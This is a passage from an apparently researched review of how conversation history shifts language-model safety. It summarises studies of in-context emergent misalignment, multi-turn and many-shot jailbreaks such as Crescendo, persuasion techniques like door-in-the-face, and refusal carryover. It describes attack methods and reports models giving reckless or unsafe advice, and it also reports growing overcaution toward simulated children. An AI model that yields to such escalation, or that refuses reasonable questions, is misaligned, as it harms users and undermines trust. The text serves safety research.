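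The fit also has limits within the experiments. Very strong steering broke the pattern and moved the answers toward 50% even after many examples. In Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect at all. The researchers fitted averages over 100 random selections of examples, so the fit describes a typical history and may be far off for a particular one. They also got a good fit on one task with three possible answers, in which the examples swapped the labels for positive, neutral and negative sentences. That task involved no persona, so the additive form isn't limited to questions about personality.

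### Broad misbehavior from narrow examples

In all of these experiments the final question resembled the examples or at least asked for the same kind of misbehavior. Research on emergent misalignment studies misbehavior that spreads beyond the kind shown in the examples. The term comes from experiments that changed a model's weights. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes how Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure computer code and found that it then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The paper adds that after common remedies, a model may behave well on ordinary tests but still misbehave when a question contains cues that resemble the bad training data.

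Afonin and colleagues reported in 2025 that examples in the context can produce the same broad misbehavior with no change to the weights. They explained it as a conflict between safety and following the context, according to *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). In a more controlled version of the experiment, Liu and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro a dialogue to continue, made up of eight questions with reckless answers about either money or extreme sports. The next question came from a set of 64 on many subjects.

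Gemini gave misaligned answers 30.6% of the time after the financial examples and 32.3% of the time after the sports examples. The rates were nearly as high on the 35 questions unrelated to money, physical risk, health or crime. For instance, when asked about loneliness after moving abroad, the model recommended cutting off all contact with friends and family at home. When the reckless answers from the examples appeared as excerpts from documents, the rate stayed below 1%. An AI judge scored the responses, and people who rated a sample without knowing the condition found similar rates.

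The effect varied greatly between models. After the financial examples, xAI's Grok 4.1 gave misaligned answers to 10.9% of the questions, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave none. Those three had a shorter test of 32 replies per condition, and a model with a true rate of 3% would give no misaligned answers in such a test about 38% of the time. Even so, their rates must be far below Gemini's. All of these models are much more capable than Claude 2.0, so whatever made larger models learn bad behavior faster in 2024 no longer determines the outcome by itself.

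The result from Liu and colleagues is compatible with the failure of narrow examples in the work by Anil and colleagues, because the two studies measured different behavior. Anil and colleagues tested whether a model would comply with a harmful request from another category, which its training had taught it to refuse. Liu and colleagues asked mostly harmless questions and checked whether the advice was bad. A model can start giving reckless advice and still refuse to help with fraud.

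In a series using one set of financial examples, Gemini's rate of bad answers was about 40% with two, four or eight examples, then fell to 27% with 16 and 8% with 64 as the model refused more often. Liu and colleagues used only one set, so the decline could come from the particular examples they added. If it comes from the number of examples instead, the belief model can't describe it in its present form, because its evidence term only grows as examples are added. It would need at least one more hypothesis, such as that the user is attempting an attack, which dozens of reckless answers might support better than eight do.

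The steering results also didn't fit the belief model's assumptions. In gpt-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, Liu and colleagues found an activation direction that tracked the misaligned condition. Steering the model away from it lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 20% to between 13% and 19%, but this effect was no clearer than the effect of steering with unrelated directions.

### From scripted examples to real conversations

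A scripted context is an extreme case of a conversation history because every example gives evidence of the same behavior. In a real chat, the assistant may be curt in one reply and friendly in the next, and most turns, such as a request for a recipe, give no evidence about whether it is psychopathic.

The belief model's counting rule suggests how much contradicting examples could matter. If k of N examples match the persona and the rest contradict it, the difference between the two groups is 2k − N, and the evidence is γ N^(−α) (2k − N). With the values from the worked example, 100 matching examples give evidence of 10 and a persona probability of 98%. If 60 match and 40 contradict it, the evidence falls to 2 and the probability to 1.8%. At that ratio, reaching the crossover would take 900 examples instead of the 36 needed when all of them match, and an even mixture would never reach it.

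Bigelow and colleagues did not test mixtures, so this is an extrapolation from their formula. Kim and colleagues found that a half-and-half mixture of harmful and harmless examples worked about as well as harmful examples alone, which is evidence against the extrapolation. But because their inputs also included instructions to misbehave, that result doesn't establish how mixed examples affect a model on their own. A direct test would keep the number of examples fixed, vary the share that show the behavior, and check whether the crossover moves as the formula predicts.

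The layout of the text also matters. Liu and colleagues placed the same kind of reckless answers in actual earlier turns, as though the model had given them, and then asked the next question. Gemini gave misaligned answers 4.8% of the time after the financial turns and 1.0% of the time after the sports turns. It had done so 53 to 68% of the time on the same questions when a single message presented the examples as a dialogue to continue. Grok gave no misaligned answers after either kind of earlier turn. This is the most relevant of these results because real conversations are made up of such turns, and it suggests that a few bad replies on one subject don't readily lead to bad replies on others. It doesn't show whether they make the same misbehavior more likely on the same subject, or what happens after many more than eight bad replies.

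Forged examples also remove the need to get a first insult from the model. In a real chat the model writes the assistant's replies, so it would have to insult the user 36 times to produce a history with 36 insults. If its chance of insulting the user started at 0.25% per turn and stayed there, the first insult would take 400 turns on average. Under the counting rule, that chance would fall with each polite reply, because each is evidence for a polite assistant. After 16 polite replies, the log-odds in the worked example would be −10 instead of −6. An ordinary conversation should therefore make a well-behaved model steadier, unless the user's messages push it toward erratic behavior or its replies change in steps small enough that each makes the next one likely.

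## Repeated pressure over many turns

In a many-shot jailbreak, the attacker writes the whole dialogue in advance, including the assistant's replies. In a multi-turn jailbreak, the model writes the assistant's replies itself, and they stay in the context. A refusal is then evidence of an assistant that refuses, while a partial answer lets the user ask for the rest.

The user also reads each reply before writing the next message, so the history and the cue change together. In the additive model, a rising rate of harmful replies could therefore come from either term. Some users just keep asking, while others start with small, harmless requests and build up, much like the foot-in-the-door technique that psychologists have studied in people.

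### Persistence up to the 51st reply

In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) tested the effect of user persistence on three open models: OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and Google's Gemma-4-26B. Each conversation began with a harmful request, either for specialized medical advice such as dosing or for information about building weapons. A second copy of the same model played a user who kept pursuing that request. Llama Guard 4, a classifier from Meta, labeled each message safe or unsafe.

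The paper counts each message as one level of depth. The opening request is at depth 0, the first reply at depth 1, and the user's next message at depth 2. A conversation that ends at depth 11 therefore has six replies, and one that ends at depth 101 has 51.

For the short conversations, Salmani and Lewis had the model write two alternative messages at each step and continued the conversation separately from each, giving 2¹¹ = 2,048 paths by depth 11. They grew ten of these trees for each model and request. Because the number of paths doubles with every message, they studied longer conversations without branching, following 2,500 per model and request to depth 101. The table gives the share of replies that Llama Guard labeled safe.

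| Model and request | First reply | 6th reply (depth 11) | 51st reply (depth 101) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

By the sixth reply, all three models were more likely than not to give an unsafe answer in the medical conversations. By the 51st, this was also true in the weapons conversations.

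In Gemma's medical conversations, most of the increase in the log-odds of an unsafe reply came early. The log-odds rose from −1.7 to 0.5 over the first five follow-ups, or about 0.44 per follow-up, and then to 1.7 over the next 45, or about 0.03 per follow-up. If every reply had counted as a matching example in the belief model with α = 0.5, the later follow-ups would have added about twice as much in total as the first five, but they added about half as much. A mixture of refusals and unsafe answers in the history could explain the slower growth. However, these figures are averages over many conversations, and individual conversations may have changed quite differently.

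The starting rates are uncertain because each tree has only two first replies. Ten trees give 20, and even 20 safe replies out of 20 are compatible with a true rate of about 86%. The paths in a tree also share most of their early messages, so 2,048 paths provide much less evidence than 2,048 independent conversations would. Neither problem could produce declines this large. The experiment shows that such a decline can happen, but it used only two requests and one automated judge, so it doesn't show how common the decline is.

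### When the user's messages become milder

Salmani and Lewis also compared the safety labels on the user's messages with those on the model's replies. Early on, many of the user's messages were unsafe, but most of the replies were safe. The user's messages then became milder, and after depth 30 to 40, around half or more were labeled safe for much of the remaining conversation. The replies still kept getting worse. If the model were responding only to the latest message, milder messages should have led to safer replies, so the earlier conversation appears to have influenced the replies.

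But a message that looks safe to a classifier may still pursue the harmful goal. For example, "Can you explain the second step in more detail?" is harmless in a fresh chat but dangerous after a page of weapons instructions. Users also have less need to repeat the original demand once they have received an unsafe answer, so their messages may be milder because the model complied. Salmani and Lewis therefore conclude only that more explicit requests can't fully explain the decline.

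The model needs the earlier text to work out what "the second step" refers to, and this would be true even if its willingness to help never changed. The earlier text might also make the model more willing to explain a dangerous step, and only this effect would lower a threshold. The experiment can't separate the two effects because the length of the conversation, the user's arguments and the model's own concessions all increased together. Salmani and Lewis add that the hostile conversation may have affected how the judge scored the replies.

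Repeated chances can't explain the decline, however, because Salmani and Lewis report the share of safe replies at each depth.

### Failure at the first follow-up

Writing all of the user's messages in advance stops the user from adapting. *TAF-MED* (Jamil and Schmitt, 2026) does this for 500 invented medical conversations of three turns each. The user first describes a serious condition, such as a dental abscess with facial swelling, says they plan to treat it without a doctor, and asks for guidance on medication. The next two messages seek the same guidance in a different form, for example by asking what doctors normally prescribe.

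The study tested eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and kept each model's earlier replies in its context. A reply counted as unsafe if it advanced the user's plan, for instance by recommending a drug or a dose, even if it included a warning. GPT-4o judged the replies, and its verdicts matched the joint verdict of two physicians on 94.3% of a sample of 1,200 replies.

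In 2,915 of the 4,000 conversations, the first reply was safe. Of these, 61.4% later contained an unsafe reply, and in most cases it came at the first follow-up:

| | Conversations | Share of safe starts |
|---|---|---|
| Safe first reply | 2,915 | 100% |
| First unsafe reply at the first follow-up | 1,565 | 53.7% |
| First unsafe reply at the second follow-up | 224 | 7.7% |

The rate of later failure ranged from 24.4% for xAI's Grok 4.3 to 96.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Safer first replies did not always mean fewer later failures. Gemini gave fewer unsafe first replies than GPT-5.4 Mini (25.8% against 33.8%) but failed more often after a safe start.

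Across all 4,000 conversations, the share of unsafe replies rose from 26.4% in the first reply to 63.0% in the second, then fell to 53.1% in the third. Of the 2,521 conversations with an unsafe second reply, 495 had a safe third one. The model could therefore return to safe replies after an unsafe one, though the user had already received the unsafe advice.

Only one exchange came before the first follow-up, so a long buildup of pressure can't explain most of these failures. Among the 1,350 conversations that got past the first follow-up without an unsafe reply, 17% failed at the second, a lower rate than at the first. If pressure accumulated steadily, we would expect the risk to rise with each follow-up. The drop doesn't show that the models became more resistant, because the remaining conversations probably included a larger share of cautious models and easier cases.

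After a safe first reply, the rate of unsafe answers depended heavily on the type of question. Models answered unsafely 79.9% of the time when the question involved a comparison with other people, 75.5% when it was presented as educational, and 21.5% when it was about getting medicine from a pharmacy. The models might well have answered the educational questions in a fresh chat too, where the answers would be ordinary medical information. Those answers were unsafe here because the user had announced a dangerous plan two messages earlier.

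Jamil and Schmitt consider the pattern consistent with models giving too little weight to that plan when they answer later questions. If so, the failure is the opposite of a lowered threshold, because the history should have made the models more cautious but had too little effect to offset a milder-looking cue. Sending the follow-up questions in fresh chats would test this. If the models gave the same information just as often, the declared plan had made no difference to them.

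### Whether an average can show a sudden change

Cao, Jing and colleagues (2025) seemed to find a more abrupt pattern with their benchmark, *SafeDialBench*. They tested 19 models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, on 4,053 dialogues of 3 to 10 turns in English and Chinese. They report that safety scores fluctuated in the first three turns and fell significantly after the fourth. This could suggest that a model can withstand pressure for about four turns before its responses become less safe.

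The result comes from only one of the benchmark's seven attack methods, the use of fallacious arguments. Human annotators wrote the user's messages to lead toward unsafe content, so the fall may simply reflect when the more dangerous messages usually appear. GPT-4, Doubao or ChatGLM wrote the replies in the history when the annotators created the dialogues, so a tested model's own concessions can't have caused the fall. The dialogues also differ in length, so an average at turn 8 leaves out every dialogue with fewer than eight turns.

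The later experiments show no safe period of this kind. Jamil and Schmitt found most failures at the second turn, and Salmani and Lewis found that safety began to decline around depth 3 or 4, which is about the second reply. The number of turns before a failure seems to depend heavily on what the messages contain.

Even with better controls, averages would not show whether conversations change gradually or abruptly. Suppose each of 100 conversations switches permanently from safe to unsafe replies, and the switch is equally likely at any of 50 turns. The average share of safe replies would fall by about two percentage points per turn, even though every conversation changed abruptly. The average would look the same if the chance of a safe reply fell by two points per turn in every conversation. A steep fall in the average is also ambiguous, because it can appear when the researchers' script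 introduces a harsher message at the same turn each time.

The order of safe and unsafe replies within a conversation can rule out a permanent switch to unsafe behavior, because after such a switch no safe reply would follow an unsafe one. In the medical conversations, a safe reply followed an unsafe second reply about 20% of the time, so the switch wasn't permanent in those cases. But this figure doesn't measure carryover from one reply to the next, because pooling a model that nearly always fails with one that rarely does would also make unsafe replies cluster in the same conversations.

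A researcher could look for a sudden change in one conversation by sampling many replies at each turn and estimating the probability of an unsafe one. A jump from 5% to 80% after one mild message would be much better evidence of a tipping point than an average over different conversations. The researcher would still have to check whether the message alone caused the jump, for example by sending it after a neutral conversation.

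### How escalation changes a model's activations

Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, examined model activations to look for an explanation of why Crescendo works. Crescendo is a multi-turn jailbreak that moves gradually from harmless questions toward a harmful goal and refers back to the model's own replies. The researchers asked whether the model's activations distinguish the harmful reply at the end of such a conversation from a harmless one.

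The researchers first trained a classifier on activations from 2,400 harmless and 2,400 harmful single exchanges. It was at least 99.7% accurate on held-out exchanges. They then took the final replies from five successful Crescendo conversations and had the model process the same text of each reply with more and more of the preceding conversation, first after only the last user message, then after the last two turns, and so on up to the full conversation. Each time, they measured the share of the reply's tokens that the classifier labeled harmful.

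As the researchers added earlier turns, the harmful share tended to fall, usually most sharply when they added just one turn before the last. With the full conversation included, the activations for the harmful reply were closer to those for harmless text. When the researchers instead put a direct request for the same content before the reply, the harmful share rose considerably. The reply was identical in every condition, so the difference had to come from the context.

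This suggests that a model may give a harmful answer because the context keeps its activations close to those for harmless text, so its safety training has little effect. The user doesn't have to overcome a refusal if no step triggers one. In the additive model, the history would weaken the cue for refusal, which would produce the same visible behavior as a stronger tendency to comply.

It could also explain why a defense that works on single messages fails in conversations. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the original Llama-3-8B and a version with circuit breakers, a form of training that disrupts the activations associated with harmful content. In earlier tests, circuit breakers had cut the average success rate of several single-turn attacks to 3.8%. Automated Crescendo attacks succeeded 54.2% of the time against the protected model and 64.2% against the original.

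The gap between 3.8% and 54.2% is partly due to different requests and the automated attacker's ability to retry. The AI scorer's judgments also sometimes differed from the researchers' definition of success. But the two models differed little under the same attack, which shows that circuit breakers gave much less protection here.

The researchers then tested how much the model's own replies contributed. When they prevented the model from using its earlier replies while it processed the last one, the harmful share rose in some conversations and changed little in others, where the user's messages may have been enough to produce the effect. Putting the entire conversation into one user message also made almost no difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro, by contrast, gave reckless advice far more often after a dialogue inside one message than after actual turns. The two experiments used different models,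 and the first measured activations for a reply already written, while the Gemini experiment measured what the model wrote.

The explanation remains tentative because all five conversations were successful attacks on small models from one family. Without failed attempts, it isn't clear that the shift in activations distinguishes attacks that succeed from those that fail. The classifier had also seen only single exchanges, and Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that it may have been responding to some other difference between those and longer conversations. One control would be to put an unrelated harmless conversation of the same length before the harmful reply. If the harmful share fell just as much, gradual escalation would not be the cause.

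### Pressure that makes a model more cautious

Repeated questions can also make a model less helpful. In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026) had a language model play a child aged 7 to 11 who asked follow-up questions for five turns. Some of the simulated children had goals that gradually pushed the assistant toward an unsuitable explanation. A judge scored each reply from 1 to 5 on qualities such as safety, emotional support and suitability for the child's age.

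The average score declined over the turns, mainly because the models gave more generic refusals and less emotional support, especially Meta's Llama models. Harmful content did not generally increase. Telling the model the child's age raised the scores but didn't significantly change how fast they declined. Larger or newer models, including Gemma-4-31B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini, were more stable.

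Arif and colleagues also report a drop of up to 0.959 points from the first score to the lowest of the next four. But the lowest of four scores will usually be below the first even if nothing is getting worse. If the scores varied at random with a standard deviation of 0.5, the expected drop would be about half a point. The trend across all five turns is better evidence of a decline.

A current frontier model may have a related tendency. Anthropic's developer guide *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* lists "caution that builds up" among the model's patterns. A test that counted only harmful replies would score growing caution as an improvement, even if the model had begun to refuse reasonable questions.

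### Results for frontier models

The models with the steepest measured declines are mostly small or no longer the latest, so their results can't be assumed to hold for the strongest systems. Anthropic's reports on its 2026 models describe multi-turn safety as roughly stable from one release to the next. In June, Anthropic found Claude Sonnet 5 comparable overall to Sonnet 4.6 on safeguards and harmlessness, after updating its multi-turn tests to reflect changes in how people attack models. Such updates keep the tests relevant but make it harder to compare scores from reports published months apart.

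In July, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 behaved much like Opus 4.8 over multiple turns. Its replies about harm reduction, or making risky activities less dangerous, were sometimes longer and more detailed than desirable. In new multi-turn tests on elections, Opus 5 gave fewer failed and borderline responses than its predecessor. Safety instructions in the system prompt improved how it handled harmful requests in both single-turn and multi-turn tests.

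Single-turn and multi-turn safety can also change differently between releases, so developers need to measure both. Anthropic reported in September that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but did about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn tests. All of these comparisons are with earlier models, so they don't show how much more likely a model is to fail at turn 20 than at turn 1.

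OpenAI reports larger gains for GPT-6 Astra, which it tests on multi-turn jailbreaks separately from a fixed set of jailbreak prompts. It says Astra is more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol over longer trajectories, based on offline tests and jailbreak attempts by internal and external testers. In a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. That set isn't specifically multi-turn, so the improvement may not be as large in long conversations.

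The best direct comparison of single-turn and multi-turn attacks comes from Cisco, a networking and security company, and covers somewhat older models. Single-turn attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 2.19% of the time, and multi-turn attacks succeeded 11.16% of the time. For GPT-5.4, the rates were 2.74% and 24.68%. These rates are much lower than those for the small open models, although the tests used different requests and judges.

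If a multi-turn attack counts as successful after one unsafe reply, repeated attempts alone could explain increases of this size, even if the conversation weakened neither model. With a 2.19% chance of success per attempt, about five independent attempts would give an 11% chance of at least one success. At 2.74%, about ten would give a 24% chance, although real attempts within a conversation aren't independent.

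A product setting can affect attack success more than the number of turns does. In Cisco's tests, multi-turn attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast succeeded 44.83 percentage points less often with its reasoning mode on than with it off. By comparison, the success rates of single-turn and multi-turn attacks on GPT-5.4 differed by about 22 points.

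## Experiments that keep the last message the same

Several studies have kept the last message fixed and varied only the history before it. Some adapt persuasion techniques that psychologists first studied in people. In the foot-in-the-door technique, the requester starts with something small and then asks for more. *Foot-In-The-Door* (2025) describes a 1966 study by Freedman and Fraser, in which people who had displayed a small sign supporting safe driving were much more willing to put up a large, obtrusive one. In the door-in-the-face technique, the requester first asks for too much, gets a refusal, and then makes the smaller request they intended from the start.

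In Cialdini and colleagues' original door-in-the-face experiment (1975), 50.0% of people who had first refused a large request agreed to a smaller one, compared with 16.7% of those who heard only the smaller one, so the odds of agreeing were five times as high. A later analysis of many studies, which Jordan cites, found that the odds were only 1.46 times as high on average. Psychologists still disagree about why the technique works.

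### After an earlier agreement

Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, tested seven principles of persuasion on Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. In 126,000 conversations, half of which included a persuasive element, they asked the models how to make regulated substances. Across all seven principles, the models gave at least partial help 35.3% of the time without persuasion and 51.3% with it.

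The largest increase came from commitment, the foot-in-the-door technique, in which the model first answered an easier request of the same kind and then received the target request. Compliance was 83%, compared with 47% when the target request came alone. The other principles mostly changed the wording of a single message, for example by attributing the request to an expert, so they provide little evidence about the effect of accumulated history.

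The increase from 47% to 83% is about 1.7 in log-odds. It looks dramatic partly because the starting point was close to 50%. Meincke and colleagues had chosen substances for which the models sometimes complied and sometimes refused. For a request that a model grants 1% of the time, the same increase in log-odds would raise compliance to only about 5%.

The comparison also doesn't show which aspect of the earlier exchange mattered. The model had agreed to something, but it had also spent a turn on the same subject and produced an answer it could draw on in its next reply. Asking a harmless question on the same subject before the target request would help separate these explanations. Meincke and colleagues also warn against ranking the principles by their results, because the effects depended heavily on how each prompt expressed the principle.

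### Nine models after one earlier turn

Jordan included a harmless question as a control, but with a different kind of request. The experiment used nine production models (models that companies offer to customers) and 60 items that each asked for one critical opinion. One item asked which advertising agency the model considered most complacent about problems the agency had known about for years. The larger version of this item asked the model to rank every agency, declare the ranking objectively correct, and state that anyone who disagreed was a fool or brainwashed.

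Each model received each item ten times per condition and wrote its own reply to the earlier message. The table gives the share of conversations in which the model then named a pick.

| Model | Fresh chat | After a harmless question on the topic | After an unrelated large request | After the larger version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 44.0% | 65.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 3.7% | 17.3% |
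| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 16.3% | 32.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 4.7% | 13.5% | 37.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 35.3% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 33.0% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 3.7% | 2.0% | 12.0% |

The models usually refused both kinds of large request. The figures for unrelated requests come from separate runs, where the fresh-chat rates were within about two points of those shown.

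One harmless question lowered compliance on all nine models, by 17.8 points on average. The drop ranged from 3.7 points on Opus 4.8, which rarely complied anyway, to 34.5 points on GPT-5 mini. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that every turn makes a model a little more willing to comply, since the first turn should then have raised compliance slightly. One turn is very little context, so the result doesn't rule out higher compliance after forty turns, but something other than the number of turns would have to explain it.

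The reason for the drop is unclear. Opus 5 mostly refused these items in fresh chats on the ground that it would be guessing, not that the request was wrong. A factual question may strengthen that objection by starting the conversation as an exchange of facts. Jordan didn't test a harmless question on a different topic, which would show whether the earlier turn's subject matters.

Both studies tested GPT-5 mini. In one, asking the harmless question first cut its compliance by 34.5 points, while making the larger request first made no reliable difference. In the other, by Meincke and colleagues, an earlier agreement raised the share of requests it didn't refuse by 33.1 points, according to Jordan. The target requests were different, so the effect sizes aren't directly comparable, but whether an earlier turn raises or lowers compliance seems to depend on the turn's content.

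### After refusing something larger

In Jordan's experiment, door-in-the-face raised compliance in four of the five Anthropic models. Compliance rose the most percentage points in Opus 5, from 29.3% to 65.8%, which multiplied the odds of compliance by about 4.6. On average across these requests, the earlier turn lowered the threshold enough that the model went from usually refusing the same final message to usually complying with it.

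The same procedure lowered compliance by 16.0 points on Haiku 4.5, 15.5 on GPT-5.6 Sol and 23.0 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Differences between the items don't explain why the effect went in opposite directions across models. Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro complied at similar rates in fresh chats, yet on 29 of the 60 items the larger request raised Opus 5's compliance and lowered Gemini's.

Which model seems most responsive depends on whether the increase is measured in percentage points or log-odds. Opus 4.8 gained only 13.7 points, compared with 36.5 for Opus 5, but it started at 3.7%. In log-odds, its increase was about 1.7, slightly more than the 1.5 for Opus 5. These figures are approximate because they come from averages over items that varied widely.

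The unrelated requests help separate the effect of any earlier refusal from the effect of retreating from a larger version of the same request. On Opus 5, an unrelated large request raised compliance by 16.8 points, and making the large request relevant raised it by another 21.5. On Haiku 4.5, an unrelated large request reduced compliance almost to zero, and making it relevant restored about 12 points. Compliance was higher with the relevant request than with the unrelated one on every model, though the difference was too small to be reliable on GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models therefore differ mainly in how they respond to any earlier refusal, and retreating from a larger version of the same request seems to raise compliance on most of them.

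Opus 5 cleanly refused the larger request only 57.5% of the time and often gave part of the ranking, so "after a refusal" is not quite accurate for this model. It answered the smaller request 42.3% of the time after a clean refusal and at least 97% of the time in the remaining conversations, which is unsurprising if it had already named the worst agency. When Jordan kept only the clean refusals and compared each item with its own fresh-chat rate, the gain was still 33.7 points, or 27.0 when every conversation counted equally. Partial answers therefore explain some of the main result, but not all of it.

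### Opinions are different from dangerous content

None of the 60 items is a dangerous request. A model that names an advertising agency in one conversation and declines to in another is inconsistent, but either reply could be reasonable. The results show that one earlier turn can greatly change a borderline decision, but they would be a poor guide to how easily a model gives out weapons instructions.

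Jordan also tested six of the models on requests from public benchmarks that each model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. Most were for something usable, such as instructions, code or a message to send. Door-in-the-face did not significantly increase compliance on any model. Compliance on Opus 5 fell by 13.3 points, but with only 30 items the true effect could be anywhere from a 33-point fall to a 7-point rise. The harmless question also no longer made models stricter, so that effect may be limited to requests for opinions.

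Changing the request had a much larger effect than changing the history. Jordan rewrote 265 of the requests for usable content to ask for an explanation of the same topic, and in 263 cases the model answered every time. This isn't a way around the refusal, because the user no longer received the usable content. In the additive model, a large difference in the cue can outweigh anything the earlier turns add.

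Jordan suggests that a model tends to continue the position its last reply took. A model that has refused to call a ranking objectively correct can still offer a single opinion without contradicting itself, but one that has refused to write a set of instructions would contradict itself by writing a shorter set. This would explain why the technique fails on requests for usable content, but it doesn't explain why an unrelated refusal makes Opus 5 more likely to comply and Haiku 4.5 less likely.

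The models probably resisted for some reason other than recognizing the technique, since none of the 5,400 replies that followed the larger request mentioned a persuasion tactic. But *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (Dolan, 2026) reports that in Meincke and Shapiro's own tests, compliance dropped sharply when newer models detected an attempt to persuade them. A user's history of obvious manipulation might therefore make such a model less likely to comply.

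### Carryover as a Markov chain

If models continue the position of their last reply, refusals should tend to follow refusals. Jordan cites a 2025 red-teaming study by Singhania and colleagues in which attack success fell from 54.7% to 6.6% in conversations that began with a refusal. But a model is more likely to begin with a refusal when the request is plainly harmful, and it would probably refuse such a request later whatever it had said first.

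Simhi and colleagues studied this pattern in conversations of 20 turns. They treated each conversation as a Markov chain, a process that moves between states with probabilities that depend only on its current state. For refusals there are two states, because a reply either refuses or doesn't. Counting how often one state follows another gives a transition matrix. On one set of sensitive requests, the average over three open models was:

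| Last reply | Next reply refuses | Next reply doesn't refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Didn't refuse | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The trace of the matrix is the sum of the two probabilities of staying in the same state:

0.90 + 0.67 = 1.57

If the last reply made no difference, both rows would be the same. For example, if the model refused with probability 0.77 after either kind of reply, the trace would be 0.77 + 0.23 = 1. A trace above 1 means that behaviors tend to repeat, and one below 1 means that they tend to alternate. Subtracting 1 from the trace gives the size of the effect as a difference between two probabilities, here 0.90 − 0.33 = 0.57.

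The mean trace across six sets of questions was 1.31. The two refusal sets had the highest traces, 1.57 and 1.59. The two sycophancy sets, which tested whether a model went along with what a user said they believed about their own answer, had traces of 1.14 and 1.33, and the two factual-error sets had traces of 1.12 and 1.13. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had traces from 0.99 to 1.40 on the factual and sycophancy questions. Simhi and colleagues didn't test those two models on refusals because the companies' own filters would have interfered.

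Even the highest of these values implies a short memory. In a two-state chain with a trace of 1.57, one refusal raises the chance of another by 57 points on the next turn, 32 points on the turn after that and 6 points after five turns. The chain settles into a stable mixture of refusals and answers, so it can't represent pressure that builds until the model gives way. Simhi and colleagues found that replies two and three turns back had some additional influence, but much less than the last reply.

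### How similar questions imitate carryover

Because Simhi and colleagues placed similar questions next to each other, even a model that ignored its history could have had a high trace.

Suppose half the questions are dangerous and the model refuses 95% of them. The other half are harmless and it refuses 5% of those. It decides each case separately, so if the questions arrive in random order, the trace is 1. Now suppose all the dangerous questions come together in one long block and all the harmless ones in another. A refusal nearly always means that the conversation is in the dangerous block, where the next question will probably get a refusal too. The chance of a second refusal is

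(0.95² + 0.05²) / (0.95 + 0.05) = 0.905

By the same calculation, the chance that one answer follows another is also 0.905. The trace is 1.81, although no reply has influenced the next.

Shuffling the questions reduced the mean trace from 1.31 to 1.06. On the refusal sets, the mean fell to 1.09 and 1.04. Simhi and colleagues conclude that carryover depends on a coherent topic. This is plausible, because refusing a question about weapons probably has little effect on whether a model refuses one about tax. But shuffling would produce the same fall in a model without any carryover. Alternating between two topics also removed most of the pattern, and the same two explanations apply.

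The researchers therefore ran a test on Llama-3.1-8B that kept the current question the same. They drew conversations from a smaller pool so that questions recurred, and kept only the questions that had appeared both after a reply with the behavior and after a reply without it. The traces ranged from 1.03 to 1.20. The refusal sets had traces of 1.17 and 1.05, far below the original 1.57 and 1.59. The original figures averaged three models and used a larger pool, so the difference doesn't measure exactly how much similarity had contributed, but it suggests that most of the apparent carryover in refusals came from the arrangement of the questions.

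The remaining effect is better evidence, because the similarity between neighboring questions can't make a model answer the same question differently. However, the previous question and the previous reply still varied together. A question that the model refused was probably more alarming than one it answered, and the alarming text might have made the model cautious even if it hadn't refused. To isolate the effect of the reply, an experimenter has to keep the previous question the same too and change only the reply, as Yang and colleagues did with their forged replies.

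When the same question came up in several conversations, Llama sometimes showed the behavior in one and not in another. This happened for 9 to 33% of repeated questions in the sorted conversations and 8 to 25% in the shuffled ones. The software always chose the most probable token in these experiments, so chance can't explain the differences. The earlier turns must have changed those replies, but not necessarily by making the model repeat itself.

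### Whether the model is "trapped"

Simhi and colleagues also looked for a sign of carryover in the models' activations. They measured the angle between the average activation at the start of replies that showed a behavior and the average at the start of replies that didn't. The angle was 34 to 67 degrees for refusals, 15 to 28 degrees for sycophancy, and 6 to 14 degrees for factual errors. Across the three models and six sets of questions, larger angles went with larger traces (correlation 0.78).

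They describe this as a geometric trap, in which a model has to turn through a large angle to change its behavior. The shuffled conversations are evidence against the idea that the angle itself holds the model in place. Their angles were about as large, but their traces were close to 1, so the models switched between refusing and answering with little sign of being held back. A large angle may only mean that refusals and answers are easy to tell apart. Refusals often open with a standard phrase such as "I'm sorry," which could separate their activations from those of answers at the first word.

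The correlation is based on only 18 points, which cluster by type of behavior. Anything that makes refusals both more distinctive and more sensitive to how the questions are arranged would produce a similar figure. Simhi and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't establish a cause.

### Continuous and reset conversations

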